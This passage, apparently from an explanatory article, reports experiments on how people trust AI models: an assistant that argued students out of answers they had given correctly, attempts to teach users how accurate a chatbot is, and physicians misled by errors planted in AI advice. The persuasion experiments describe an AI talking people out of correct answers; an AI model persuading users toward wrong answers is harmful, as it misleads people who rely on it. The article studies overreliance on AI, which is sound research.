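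The researchers had chosen the fifth question because the student was unsure about it, which made persuasion easy. The 48% persuasion rate in the last section comes from a harder test, the third experiment, which randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. There, the student had answered the last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant's arguments seem to explain much of the persuasion. Across the whole experiment, 42% of students gave in after a conversation, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint with the same answer.

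Students without feedback had some idea of how good their assistant was, but they didn't act on it. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

An AI company can't provide this kind of feedback on ordinary questions, but it could give new users a few practice questions with known answers, including some that its chatbot gets wrong. The choice of questions would matter a lot. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a new user checks five typical ones, there is a 77% chance that all five are right, in which case the user learns only to trust the chatbot. A practice set with more errors would teach users what errors look like, but could also make the chatbot seem less accurate than it is.

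Longer training doesn't make people immune. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, researchers planted errors in the AI advice given to some of them, and the errors still misled them. The trial compared this group with trained physicians who got sound advice, so it measured the harm done by the errors, not whether the training helped. Physicians without the training might have made just as many mistakes or far more. Finding out would require giving the same flawed advice to an untrained group.
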